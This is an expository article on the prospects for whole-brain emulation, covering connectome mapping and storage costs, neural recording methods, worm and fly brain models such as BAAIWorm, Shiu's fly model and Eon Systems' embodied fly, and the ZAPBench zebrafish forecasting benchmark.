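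Even if the cost for small animals falls to $1 per neuron, human neurons will probably cost more because there is more tissue per neuron to slice, image and trace. Dividing brain volume by neuron count gives about 600 to 800 cubic micrometres per neuron in a zebrafish larva, 6,300 in a mouse and 14,000 in a human. In the human cortex sample, the figure is 62,500, around a hundred times that of the fish. A human axon can also run for many centimetres, and one uncorrected break in the tracing can separate a cell from most of its targets.

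Schons estimates that proofreading alone would cost about $1,000 per rodent neuron, or $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. A 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated $100 to $300 per neuron for the same work, or $7 billion to $21 billion in total. Part of the difference may come from the cerebellum, where most mouse neurons are small and should be quicker to check than the large cells of the cortex. Schons now thinks that new methods could bring the cost of the first whole mouse map down to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. By simple extrapolation, he estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion, assuming that software takes over nearly all the proofreading.

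Imaging would be a huge task even with perfect software. The Wellcome report calculated that 20 electron microscopes would need five years to image a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,700 times the volume, so at the same speed 27,000 microscopes would need ten years.

The images also need a lot of storage. At a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction, one cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels. At two bytes each, that is 2 petabytes, similar to the 1.4 petabytes of the human cortex sample. Images of a whole mouse brain would need about 1 exabyte (10¹⁸ bytes), and those of a human brain 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes). If storage cost $10 per terabyte, one copy of the human images would cost $20 billion to $28 billion.

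Zanichelli and colleagues cite AI-based compression methods that shrink such images by up to 128 times, which would reduce the human total to between 16 and 22 exabytes. The finished wiring diagram, a list of 100 trillion connections, would take up about 450 terabytes by the earlier calculation, less than a millionth of the space needed for the raw images.

### Recording neurons at work

Three recording methods can pick out single cells.

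In calcium imaging, researchers genetically modify an animal so that its neurons make a fluorescent protein. When a neuron fires an electrical spike, calcium enters the cell and the protein glows more brightly. A microscope can film many thousands of cells this way, but the glow outlasts the spike, and several spikes close together blur into one signal. Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond directly to the cell's voltage. It can show individual spikes, but the light is fainter and the recordings are shorter. Electrodes on thin probes pushed into the brain detect spikes with millisecond precision. Each probe reaches only the neurons close to it and damages some tissue, and it can be hard to tell which neuron produced a signal.

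| Animal | Method | Neurons recorded at once | Share of neurons | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | calcium imaging | about 150 | about 50% | 1.7 |
| Zebrafish larva | calcium imaging | 70,000 to 80,000 | 70 to 90% | about 1 |
| Zebrafish larva | voltage imaging | 25,000 to 33,000 | 25 to 33% | over 200 |
| Fruit fly | calcium imaging | whole brain, but cells not separated | — | 28 |
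| Mouse | calcium imaging | about 1 million | 1.4% | 2 |
| Mouse | electrodes | up to a few thousand | under 0.01% | (millisecond timing) |
| Human | electrodes | up to about 1,000 per implant | about 0.000001% | (millisecond timing) |

The small animals are difficult to record for different reasons. A crawling worm bends into loops and swings its head by nearly twice its own width each second, so software loses track of which neuron is which. Schons says the best recordings of freely moving worms cover less than a third of the neurons, although the table's figure, from Zanichelli and colleagues, comes from worms that could move. In a fruit fly, the air-filled tubes that carry oxygen to the brain scatter and distort the light. The fast whole-brain recording also blurs over 10 micrometres in depth, while a fly's cell bodies are only 2 to 6 micrometres wide.

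A zebrafish larva is transparent and lies still in a gel, which makes it the easiest of these animals to film. *Improving brain models with ZAPBench* (Lückmann and Januszewski, 2025) introduced a two-hour recording of more than 70,000 neurons. It has one image a second, which is too slow for neurons that may fire dozens of times in that time. The voltage recording is fast enough, but it comes from a single fish.

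Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. That still appears to be true. Schons repeated the point in 2026, and the zebrafish connectome released that year relies on a recording of about 70,000 neurons. The shares in the table assume that a zebrafish larva has 100,000 neurons. If the new count of 140,000 is right, the largest fish recordings cover only 50 to 57%, about the same as in the worm.

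Recordings of brain activity have grown quickly but still fall far short of covering a whole mouse or human brain. Schons assumes that a full recording would sample every neuron 200 times a second, which is 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. Recording one million mouse neurons at two images a second gives 2 million measurements a second, which is too few by a factor of 7,000 for the mouse and nearly 9 million for the human. Zanichelli and colleagues give two estimates of past growth: roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s, and a hundredfold since 2008. If either trend continued, recordings would cover a whole mouse brain in roughly 35 to 55 years and a human one in 60 to 100, but physical limits could stop the growth long before then.

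### Why living human brains are out of reach

Depth is the main physical limit on optical recording, because brain tissue scatters light. Even two-photon microscopy, which uses infrared light to image deeper tissue, reaches only 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres into a mouse brain. The human cortex is a few millimetres thick, and much of the brain lies centimetres beneath it. Optical recording would also require opening the skull and genetically modifying the person's neurons, which no ethics committee would allow in a healthy child.

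Electrodes can go deeper, and doctors implant them in some patients for medical reasons. But if one implant records 1,000 neurons, recording all 86 billion would take 86 million implants, which would destroy the brain. Scanners outside the skull avoid this damage but cannot distinguish single neurons.

Researchers will therefore have to infer what most human neurons do from their shape, connections and molecules. The Allen Institute expects this gap to remain even if computing power increases enormously. Mapping has an advantage because researchers can image dead tissue for years.

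### What a connectome leaves out

A connectome leaves out most of the brain's chemistry and doesn't directly measure synapse strength, although the images give clues such as a synapse's size. Many connectomes also miss gap junctions. Software can infer some of the chemistry. For example, FlyWire has assigned a main neurotransmitter to most of its neurons, but a transmitter's effect also depends on the receiving cell's receptors.

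The worm provides the most direct evidence that these omissions matter. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time and measured how other neurons in the head responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring. A major reason was that neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. A model built on the connectome alone would miss those effects even if every synapse in it were correct.

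A connectome also shows the brain at only one moment, so it contains the results of past learning but not the rules for how synapses change. Researchers can recover some of those rules by combining a connectome with other experiments. Januszewski and Jain describe a 2026 study that did this in the elephantnose fish, for a part of the hindbrain that learns to predict sensory signals.

Experiments like Randi's can measure how strongly one neuron affects another, and a connectome makes them more practical in larger brains. A fly with 140,000 neurons has about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, but only about 0.01% of them share a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) propose concentrating on those, which would leave about 2 million effects to measure. This approach assumes that unconnected neurons have little direct influence on each other, and the worm results suggest that this is sometimes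 false.

Such a programme is impossible in a human brain because it has at least 10¹⁴ synapses and there is no safe way to stimulate most of its neurons individually. Zanichelli and colleagues instead propose using small animals to learn the rules by which a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then applying those rules to maps of larger brains. The zebrafish dataset is the first chance to try this across a whole vertebrate brain, but nobody knows whether rules learned from a six-day-old fish would hold for a human cortex.

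## Worm and fly models built from wiring diagrams

Modellers who start from a connectome have to measure, assume or fit everything it leaves out. Researchers have mapped the complete connectomes of the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, so they can use these animals to study how much behaviour follows from wiring.

### OpenWorm and BAAIWorm

Scientists have been trying to simulate the worm for more than 25 years. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University published a model of its motor circuits that reacted to virtual pokes on the head but did little else. The group didn't know the neurons' electrical properties, so it used machine learning to find values that made the virtual worm respond like a real one. Many different sets of values can produce the right reaction to a poke, and most of them will fail when someone tests the model on anything else. In a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk,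 a researcher who is building a worm simulation argues that several later models have the same weakness.

OpenWorm, the best-known attempt, grew out of a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain, which the engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter in 2010. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes an international project to work out how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The software is built in modules so that users can add new data and test hypotheses. One simulates networks of neurons, and another simulates a soft body moving through fluid or gel. A 2018 overview by Sarma and colleagues, also called *OpenWorm*, treats the body as essential because a nervous system evolved to control a particular body in a particular environment.

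The project still exists, but according to Asterisk it has made little progress towards a whole-brain simulation in ten years because it lacks data. Researchers had to place a fine electrode on a living neuron to measure its electrical properties, and even a skilled team can do this with only about three neurons at once. In 2011 David Dalrymple, then at MIT, planned to activate neurons with light many thousands of times and record the effects. He wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, but he gave up his project in 2012, when the tools were not yet ready.

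BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's group at Peking University published in December 2024, is much more detailed than the early models. According to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, it includes all 302 neurons, each divided into compartments, with synapses and gap junctions placed along their branches. The body has 96 muscles and moves through a virtual fluid. As the worm moves, the concentration of food around it changes, which alters the activity of its sensory neurons and so its next movement.

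BAAIWorm takes its list of connections from the connectome. The group then repeatedly adjusted the strengths, delays and other parameters until the network matched electrical properties measured in real worms. The model crawls realistically and responds to the food gradient. Altering its synaptic connections changed its movement, so the wiring does affect what the body does. A harder test would be to make the same change in a living worm and see whether its movement changed in the same way. The model's senses are simplified, and crawling is only a small part of what a worm does.

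### Signals that the worm's wiring does not predict

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment much like the one Dalrymple had planned. The researchers held 113 genetically modified worms still but awake, activated one neuron with light every 30 seconds and recorded the others by calcium imaging. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Of those, 1,310 (6%) passed a strict statistical test for a reliable connection.

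Signals can reach a neuron indirectly, through other cells, so they needed a computer model to compare these results with the wiring. They built it from the connectome's synapse counts, standard assumptions about timing, and gene activity, which they used to estimate whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. They then activated the same neurons in the model. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but across all pairs, the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time. Some neurons responded strongly when the model predicted almost no response, and many pairs that share a synapse showed no effect.

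The model might have had the right connections but the wrong strengths. To check this, Randi and colleagues used a computer to find the best strength and sign for every connection in the map, without adding new ones. The predictions improved but were still poor. This suggests that the worm's map lacks more than the right strengths and signs, although the fit relied on simplifying assumptions.

Some of the missing signals are neuropeptides, which drift through the fluid between cells to any cell with a matching receptor. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet it activated three types of neuron that the wiring model predicted would not respond. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, the three responses shrank or disappeared. A search of the whole dataset found 53 pairs of neurons that appear to communicate only this way.

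Many of these signals were as fast as those that travel through synapses, and some took less than a second. Carlsmith's low estimate of the compute needed for neuromodulation assumed that a program would have to update such chemicals only ten times a second and in few places. His assumption could still hold at these speeds, but a model that treats neuropeptides only as a slow background influence would miss part of the worm's ordinary signalling. In larger brains the chemicals have further to drift, which may make their signals slower or weaker.

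Neuropeptides do not explain the whole mismatch, because the wiring model also predicted the mutants' responses poorly. One neuron's effect on another could vary from trial to trial, sometimes switching between excitation and inhibition. Randi and colleagues suspect that the worm's internal state and recent history matter. Their modified worms were much less active than normal ones, so some signals may differ in healthy animals.

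Randi and colleagues built another simulation directly from the measured responses. It predicted patterns in the worm's spontaneous activity better than either the synapse counts or the wiring model did. Researchers can also use the measurements to test new models. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of the core neurons that control forward and backward crawling. Its builders activated each simulated neuron in turn and compared the results with Randi's map. Without any input, the model settles into a state that favours crawling forward.

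### A whole fly brain with one fitted parameter

The best-known model of the whole fly brain is much simpler than BAAIWorm. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built it from the FlyWire connectome as follows:

1. They represented each of 127,400 neurons as a leaky integrate-and-fire point neuron. All of them have the same resting voltage (−52 millivolts), threshold (−45 millivolts) and time constants.
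2. They assigned each neuron a sign, using software that predicts the neurotransmitter at each synapse from microscope images. If more than half of a neuron's output sites appeared to release GABA or glutamate, all its connections inhibit. Otherwise they all excite.
3. They set the strength of each connection to the number of synapses multiplied by the sign and by a single constant, W, which is the same for the whole brain.
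4. They chose W so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fires at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

W is the only parameter they fitted, and its value is 0.275 millivolts. The voltage V of each neuron follows

T dV/dt = g − (V − V_rest),  τ dg/dt = −g

where g is the input from other neurons, which jumps by the strength of the connection whenever a spike arrives. The membrane's time constant T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. With these values, a spike at one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. Around 160 excitatory synapses therefore have to receive spikes at the same moment to push a resting neuron over its threshold.

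The model has no baseline firing, so no neurons fire until someone activates a group of them. It also leaves out gap junctions, neuropeptides, cell shape, internal states such as hunger, and learning.

Even so, the real wiring matters a great deal. Activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation that used the connectome's weights, but in only 1 of 100 when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the weights at random. The comparison slightly favours the real wiring, because they had chosen W to suit it.

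The model also made some surprising predictions that were correct. Earlier work suggested that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e might attract flies to low levels of salt. In the model, however, activating these neurons inhibited MN9. When Shiu and colleagues activated them with light in living flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis towards weak sugar. Strong sugar still triggered extension, as the model had predicted.

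In the fly's grooming circuit, two groups of touch neurons from the antenna connect directly to the same cell, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that the cell would respond strongly only to the first group, and recordings confirmed this, although the synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups activate it. In the model, three inhibitory neurons block the second group's signal, but nobody has yet tested this explanation in a fly.

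#### What the 91% measures

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions, and 91% agreed with their experiments. They tested 106 of the predictions in a single screen, activating one type of cell at a time and watching whether the fly extended its proboscis.

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

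The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types (95%). But only 14 of them cause the proboscis to extend, so predicting "no" every time would have been right for the other 92 (87%). More impressively, 10 of the model's 11 positive predictions were correct, covering 10 of the 14 cell types that cause extension. Excluding the screen, 84% of the model's predictions were correct.

All of these tests concern feeding and antennal grooming, two simple behaviours that biologists already understood fairly well. The sugar signal activated between 45 and 455 neurons, at most 0.4% of the model. The 91% is therefore good evidence that wiring can predict which cells take part in certain reflexes, but almost no evidence about the rest of the brain. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate and warn that it may get precise timing wrong. They also did not test whether it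 could learn or behave like a fly for a minute.

A fly's brain may be unusually suited to this approach. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil and colleagues (2024) analysed a mathematical model of the brain's wiring. They found that small, largely independent groups of neurons best described the model's activity, and that stimulating one group had little effect on the others. If real fly brains work like this, a crude model can reproduce one reflex correctly even if it gets most of the brain wrong. Pospisil and colleagues say experiments still need to test how far signals spread.

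#### Why some predictions failed

The model fails to reproduce the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which makes a real fly extend its proboscis when activated. Phantom inhibits another cell, Scapula, which in turn inhibits a cell that drives MN9. Shiu and colleagues suggest that Scapula normally fires at rest and suppresses the feeding circuit until Phantom silences it. In the model Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. The model will have the same problem with any circuit that works by silencing an inhibitory cell that fires at rest.

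Another cell type, Usnea, strongly affects feeding in real flies, though the model predicted it would not. Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, and this had the same effect as silencing the cell. Usnea's influence probably depends on chemistry that the model leaves out, as some signals in the worm do.

The model is fairly robust to changes in W. Raising W by 30% reduced the accuracy to 88%, and lowering it by 30% reduced the accuracy to 85%. The model is much more sensitive to whether glutamate excites or inhibits, which depends on the receiving cell. When Shiu and colleagues made all glutamate neurons excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false positive rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%. They had to take glutamate's effect from other experiments because the wiring diagram did not provide it.

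### A visual system trained to detect motion

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, filled in the missing parameters differently. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's brain that processes motion. The fly's eye is a grid of repeated units, so they assumed every unit has the same wiring and all neurons of one type have the same properties. This left 734 unknown parameters for about 1.5 million connections.

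Lappalainen and colleagues had no recordings to fit these parameters to, so they trained the network to detect motion, as the real circuit is thought to do. They showed it film clips and adjusted the 734 parameters until a second, smaller network could estimate the direction and speed of motion from its activity. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, and the smaller network received only the activity at a single instant, so the network with the fly's wiring had to make the comparison.

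The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared their predictions with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or darker, and the median prediction across the models was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5, the two best-known families of motion-detecting neurons.

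To find out what the wiring contributed, Lappalainen and colleagues kept it and set the other parameters at random. These networks still predicted the cells' responses to brightness well, but their responses to motion direction poorly. Predictions were also poor when the team trained networks specifying only which cell types connect, not which individual cells. In this circuit, the response to brightness follows largely from the wiring, while motion detection requires both the wiring and the right parameters.

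Lappalainen and colleagues' model therefore includes a human decision about what the circuit is for, which Shiu's does not. Biologists could choose the task with confidence because they have studied motion detection in flies for decades. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the neuroscientist Ila Fiete calls such results promising and says the challenge will be to extend them to a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do.

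### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, walks on and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. The announcement in Nemitz (2026), *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*, contrasts the fly with animations and with agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and calls it a real copy.

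Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest and describes the fly as a combination of existing models. Its brain is the model that Shiu, a member of the Eon team, built with colleagues. Its body is NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints that runs in a physics simulator. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, which Eon Systems says may be too slow for some behaviours.

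The brain model controls the legs indirectly. The team reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and uses it to steer software controllers already trained to imitate the movements of real flies.

| Behaviour | What the team feeds into the brain model | What the team reads from it |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming | virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae | descending neurons for antennal grooming |
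| Feeding | contact with sugar activates taste neurons | MN9 |
| Walking forward | taste cues | a neuron called oDN1 |
| Turning | taste cues | neurons called DNa01 and DNa02 |
| Escape | not connected to the body | not connected to the body |

The connectome provides the path from the middle column to the right-hand one. This path is an achievement for grooming and feeding, where Shiu and colleagues had tested parts of it in living flies. The team chose by hand how strongly an event in the virtual world activates the sensory neurons, and how much a given firing rate turns or speeds up the body. The trained controllers coordinate the six legs. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which work in groups, and its nerve cord does much of what the controllers do here.

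Vision has little effect on the fly's behaviour. The team runs Lappalainen and colleagues' model on what the fly "sees" and passes the activity into the brain model, but Eon Systems calls these signals somewhat "decorative".

Realistic movement is weak evidence for a realistic brain, as a deliberately absurd experiment showed in 2026. Neuroscientists connected a worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked much like a fly, although worms have no legs. Eon's fly is better grounded because its builders connected the body to fly neurons with known roles, but its gait is no more evidence for the connectome than the hybrid's was.

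The announcement, reproduced in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, also says that the earlier model without a body predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That matches its accuracy in the proboscis screen, but its accuracy across all 164 predictions was 91%. Neither figure applies to the embodied fly, because Shiu and colleagues tested their model without a body.

The brain model in Eon's simulated fly plausibly meets the 2025 review's definition of a minimal brain emulation, if one accepts the 90% threshold for neurons and a rough treatment of cell types. It is still far from an accurate emulation. Eon Systems writes that hunger, hormones, plasticity and learning are largely missing, and warns against treating the simulation as proof that structure alone can produce everything a real fly does.

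### Fly connectomes and Doom

The release of the male fly connectome on 3 September 2026 prompted many demonstrations. Within days, Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that engineers were training the connectome to play the video games *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. Others connected it to *Minecraft*, a robot and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*.

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked at the code behind these projects and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of the ones he could check do not show a full loop from sensing to acting. The *Beat Saber* fly had trained heavily on one song and made little use of its visual input, so it failed on other songs. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" both in projects that put a flexible trained network on top of it and in those that trained its connections.

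A builder could easily test his criticism by shuffling the fly's wiring at random, retraining the added layers and checking whether the system plays worse. If it plays equally well, the trained layers have learned the game and the connectome is just a complicated source of signals. A good score at *Doom* alone doesn't show whether the specific wiring matters.

One hobby project shows how much people have to add to a connectome even when they don't train the model. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a small walking machine that runs all 166,700 neurons of the male connectome with Shiu's parameters. Software does part of the fly eye's job by calculating motion from a webcam image and feeding the result straight to T4 and T5, the fly's motion detectors. Software also pools the spikes of the left and right leg motor neurons and turns them into motor speeds. Motion sensors on the machine send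 feedback to the fly's balance and leg-position neurons, which the *Doom* project, DOOMFLY, does not do. The connectome supplies everything between those inputs and outputs, but the project does not test whether a real fly would respond the same way.

Simple fly models can already run faster than real time. Shiu's model needed about five minutes to simulate one second on a single processor thread, a 300-fold slowdown. The hobbyist's version, which has more neurons, runs 1.46 times faster than real time on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

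### Copying a brain without understanding it

Supporters of emulation disagree about whether anyone has to understand a brain before copying it. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines two kinds of program. One would simulate a vast list of neurons from their measured properties and connections, and would behave like a person although nobody could explain how. The other would resemble ordinary machine-learning software, with learning rules that people can understand, and would store one person's memories as data from a scan. Byrnes thinks only the second is realistic.

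The economist Robin Hanson argues for the first in a passage from *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes. A brain's main function is to process signals, and it evolved to do so reliably, so Hanson expects the physical variables that carry signals to be fairly well isolated from everything else in the cell. Artificial ears and eyes work because engineers could separate the signals from the rest of the biology. He concludes that once scientists can copy the signal processing of every type of cell, they can copy a whole brain, because its signal processing is the sum of what its cells do.

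Byrnes uses examples to argue that cells are much harder to copy than this suggests. When a mother rat suckles her young, certain neurons in her brain fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin. Researchers took decades to build a model in which these pulses emerged from the properties of single cells, even though they knew exactly what behaviour they wanted to explain and the cells were unusually easy to reach. The model, published in 2008, had to include the release of chemicals from dendrites, which normally receive signals.

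Several of his other examples concern time. An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food learns to avoid it, apparently because the taste starts chemical changes in some neurons that last three to eight hours. A researcher who recorded those neurons for only a few minutes would not understand why they behaved differently later. Some receptors set off chains of reactions that can change which genes are active in a cell, or the cell's rules for learning. Clock genes in non-neuronal cells also influence an animal's daily rhythm. Such processes would matter a lot in a model of a child, who learns over days and years.

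Byrnes also doubts that copying a brain without understanding it would save work. He argues that the brain can't have an enormous number of circuits with distinct functions, because only about 20,000 genes specify the whole body, including the brain. If the brain has as many odd kinds of neuron and synapse as it has distinct circuits, measuring them all would take as much work as understanding the circuits.

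His most important objection is that people may be unable to tell whether a model is wrong unless they know what the circuit is for, which would also help them work out what is missing. Shiu and colleagues, for example, could identify the fly model's errors with Phantom and Usnea because earlier experiments had established what those cells do. However, the model correctly predicted that Ir94e neurons suppress feeding before anybody knew it, so a model can be right about a circuit that its builders do not understand.

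Researchers who start from connectomes mostly reply that they need more measurements, not a theory of every circuit. Randi's simulation supports them because it predicted the worm's activity from measured responses without any account of what each neuron is for. In the McGovern Institute's article, Davy Deng accepts that the worm's wiring diagram alone is not enough, and wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Another proposal, in the Asterisk essay, is to record thousands of worms and have software search for equations that fit each neuron. In their review, Zanichelli, Shiu and colleagues propose collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same small animals to find out which details matter. They add that recordings alone often fail to identify a model's parameters, so researchers also need to stimulate neurons.

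This is a good answer for worms, and perhaps for flies, but a much weaker one for humans, because researchers cannot take such measurements from most human neurons and will have to infer what those cells do. They would be most likely to miss the hidden, slow processes that Byrnes describes.

Researchers can also use a wiring diagram to work out how a brain functions, instead of simulating it without that understanding. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the connections of six cell types in the fly's visual system to predict that these cells detect the orientation of edges. Byrnes supports mapping a human connectome for the same purpose, whichever side is right.

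A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests skipping most of the biology by filming a mouse in great detail and training an artificial network to make a virtual mouse behave the same way, with brain scans added later. By Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition, a network trained only on the animal's behaviour would be a simulation rather than an emulation, since nothing would make its inner workings match the mouse's.

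Byrnes expects that if scientists learn enough about the brain to build uploads, others will use the same knowledge to build brain-like AI within a couple of years. He would prefer to be wrong, because a copied mind that nobody understood could help with research, but people could not easily modify it into something more powerful and dangerous.

Fly models may also lead us to overestimate how much we could learn from a child's wiring diagram. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar from one animal to the next, and that their wiring largely determines what their circuits do. In the mammalian cortex, much more depends on learning.

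## Models fitted to recorded brain activity

The builders of the worm and fly models above started from a wiring diagram and then looked for the missing parameters. Other modellers record many neurons in a living brain and train an artificial neural network to predict the neurons' activity. They may ignore the wiring altogether. They then test the network on recordings left out of the training, to check whether it has learned something general or only memorised its data.

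Such a network models part of the brain's internal state, the activity of its neurons, as well as outward behaviour. A model that correctly predicted every neuron's next state in every situation would have learned f, the rule in Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of an emulation. But a recording covers only the situations the animal was in, and different rules can agree in all of those and disagree in others. A model can therefore predict recorded activity very well and still be only a simulation.

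*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) models how a worm's neural activity relates to its movement. Each experiment records only some of the worm's neurons, which makes it hard to learn a model of all of them directly, so the paper treats the neurons as independent of one another once the worm's behaviour is known. Although the resulting model contains no signals between neurons, it predicts the worm's movements from neural recordings that were not used to fit it, and its postures look the same as real ones by eye.

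### ZAPBench

The most thorough public test of this approach is *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025), which uses a recording of a six-day-old zebrafish larva. The fish was held still by the head but could move its tail, and the virtual scene around it moved in response when it tried to swim. Over two hours, a microscope imaged its brain every 0.9 seconds while the fish was shown nine kinds of visual stimulus, including flashes, moving dots, rotation and darkness. Software identified 71,721 neurons in the resulting 7,879 images.

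A forecasting program receives either 4 images (about 4 seconds) or 256 images (about 4 minutes) and predicts the next 32 (about half a minute). The researchers used 70% of the recording from each of eight conditions for training, 10% for choosing between models and 20% for the final test. They used the ninth condition only for testing.

The score is the mean absolute error (MAE), which they calculate separately for each number of steps ahead:

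MAE = average of |predicted activity − recorded activity| over all neurons and test times

Activity here means a neuron's change in brightness relative to its baseline. A model's prediction error is hard to judge on its own, because a quiet brain is easier to predict than a busy one. Lueckmann and colleagues therefore added two simple forecasts for comparison, neither of which needs training. One repeats each neuron's recent average, and the other repeats its average response to earlier showings of the same stimulus.

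| Forecast | Information used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recent average | each neuron's own past | most trained models beat it |
| Stimulus average | earlier responses to the same stimulus | with 4 images, at least matched 67 of 120 model runs half a minute ahead |
| Linear | each neuron's own past | weakest trained model with 256 images |
| Time-Mix | each neuron's own past | close to the best with 256 images |
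| TSMixer | the past of all neurons | no clear gain over Time-Mix |
| U-Net | the film of the whole brain | best with 4 images, especially one step ahead |

Neurons in a brain influence one another, but Time-Mix applies one formula to each neuron separately, so no neuron in the model can affect another. It still forecasts about as well as TSMixer, which can use information from other neurons. A model can therefore score well on this benchmark without containing anything like a circuit. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that existing models make poor use of information from other neurons.

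The errors also tend to be larger in the pallium, a region that probably plays a role in learning and memory, which any model of a developing mind would need to reproduce accurately.

In February 2026 the best model designed by people was still a U-Net, according to *Aster* (2026). Its error was 0.0182 when predicting one step ahead from 4 images, and it took 36 hours to train on 16 GPUs. Aster, an AI system that repeatedly writes, tests and revises programs, produced a model with the same error in two and a half days, using 190 times less computation. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to have AI write forecasting programs for the same fish.

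Nobody knows how much lower the error could go. Even a perfect model would make some errors, because neurons release their transmitters partly at random and the fish responds to smells, sounds and touch that the experimenters did not control. The MAE is also a poor measure of whether a forecast resembles real brain activity. If a neuron may either fire strongly or stay silent, a forecast of moderate activity can score well while matching neither outcome.

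Scores from different recordings are not comparable either. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an error below 0.02 one step ahead, close to the U-Net's, but its model predicts the probability of a spike instead of a change in brightness, and its data come from different fish.

### Why many models fit the same recording

Suppose that neurons A and B always fire together during a recording, and that neuron C fires just after them. A modeller might describe C's activity as

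C(t+1) = w_A·A(t) + w_B·B(t)

where w_A and w_B are the strengths of the two connections. Since A and B are always equal, any two strengths that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. C might listen only to A, only to B, or to both equally, and more hours of the same behaviour would not help to decide.

Silencing A would distinguish between models that no amount of observation could separate. If C depends only on A, C will stop firing. If it depends only on B, its activity will not change, and if it depends on both equally, its activity will halve.

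The problem is severe in a real brain. Consider a model of the ZAPBench fish in which each neuron's next value is a weighted sum of the present values of all 71,721 neurons. Each neuron then has 71,721 unknown strengths, but the recording contains only 7,878 steps from one image to the next, and each step supplies one equation. This leaves at least

71,721 − 7,878 = 63,843

independent ways to change one neuron's strengths without changing the fit at all. The true number is higher, because much of the activity repeats itself. Neurons outside the recording add another ambiguity, since two cells may fire together because one drives the other or because an unseen cell drives both.

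A wiring diagram reduces the number of connection strengths that a model has to fit. If the diagram shows that a neuron receives input from only a few hundred others, the same recording supplies far more equations than unknown strengths. This is the main reason for mapping the ZAPBench fish's connectome, but the map is still a draft, and no forecasting result that uses it appears to have been published yet.

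#### A test in a simulated fish

The best evidence so far about what the connectome will add comes from a simulated fish whose wiring is known exactly. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used simZFish, a simulated larva that swims and turns to follow moving scenery. They studied a part of its circuit with 36 units, which stand for groups of neurons. They recorded all 36 units under four patterns of visual motion, used three patterns to find models, and kept the fourth to test the models on an unfamiliar stimulus.

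A language model wrote forecasting programs, scored them and improved the most promising ones. The best program had just over a tenth of the error of standard methods on the three familiar patterns. It did much worse on the fourth because it relied on statistical shortcuts that worked only for the familiar stimuli.

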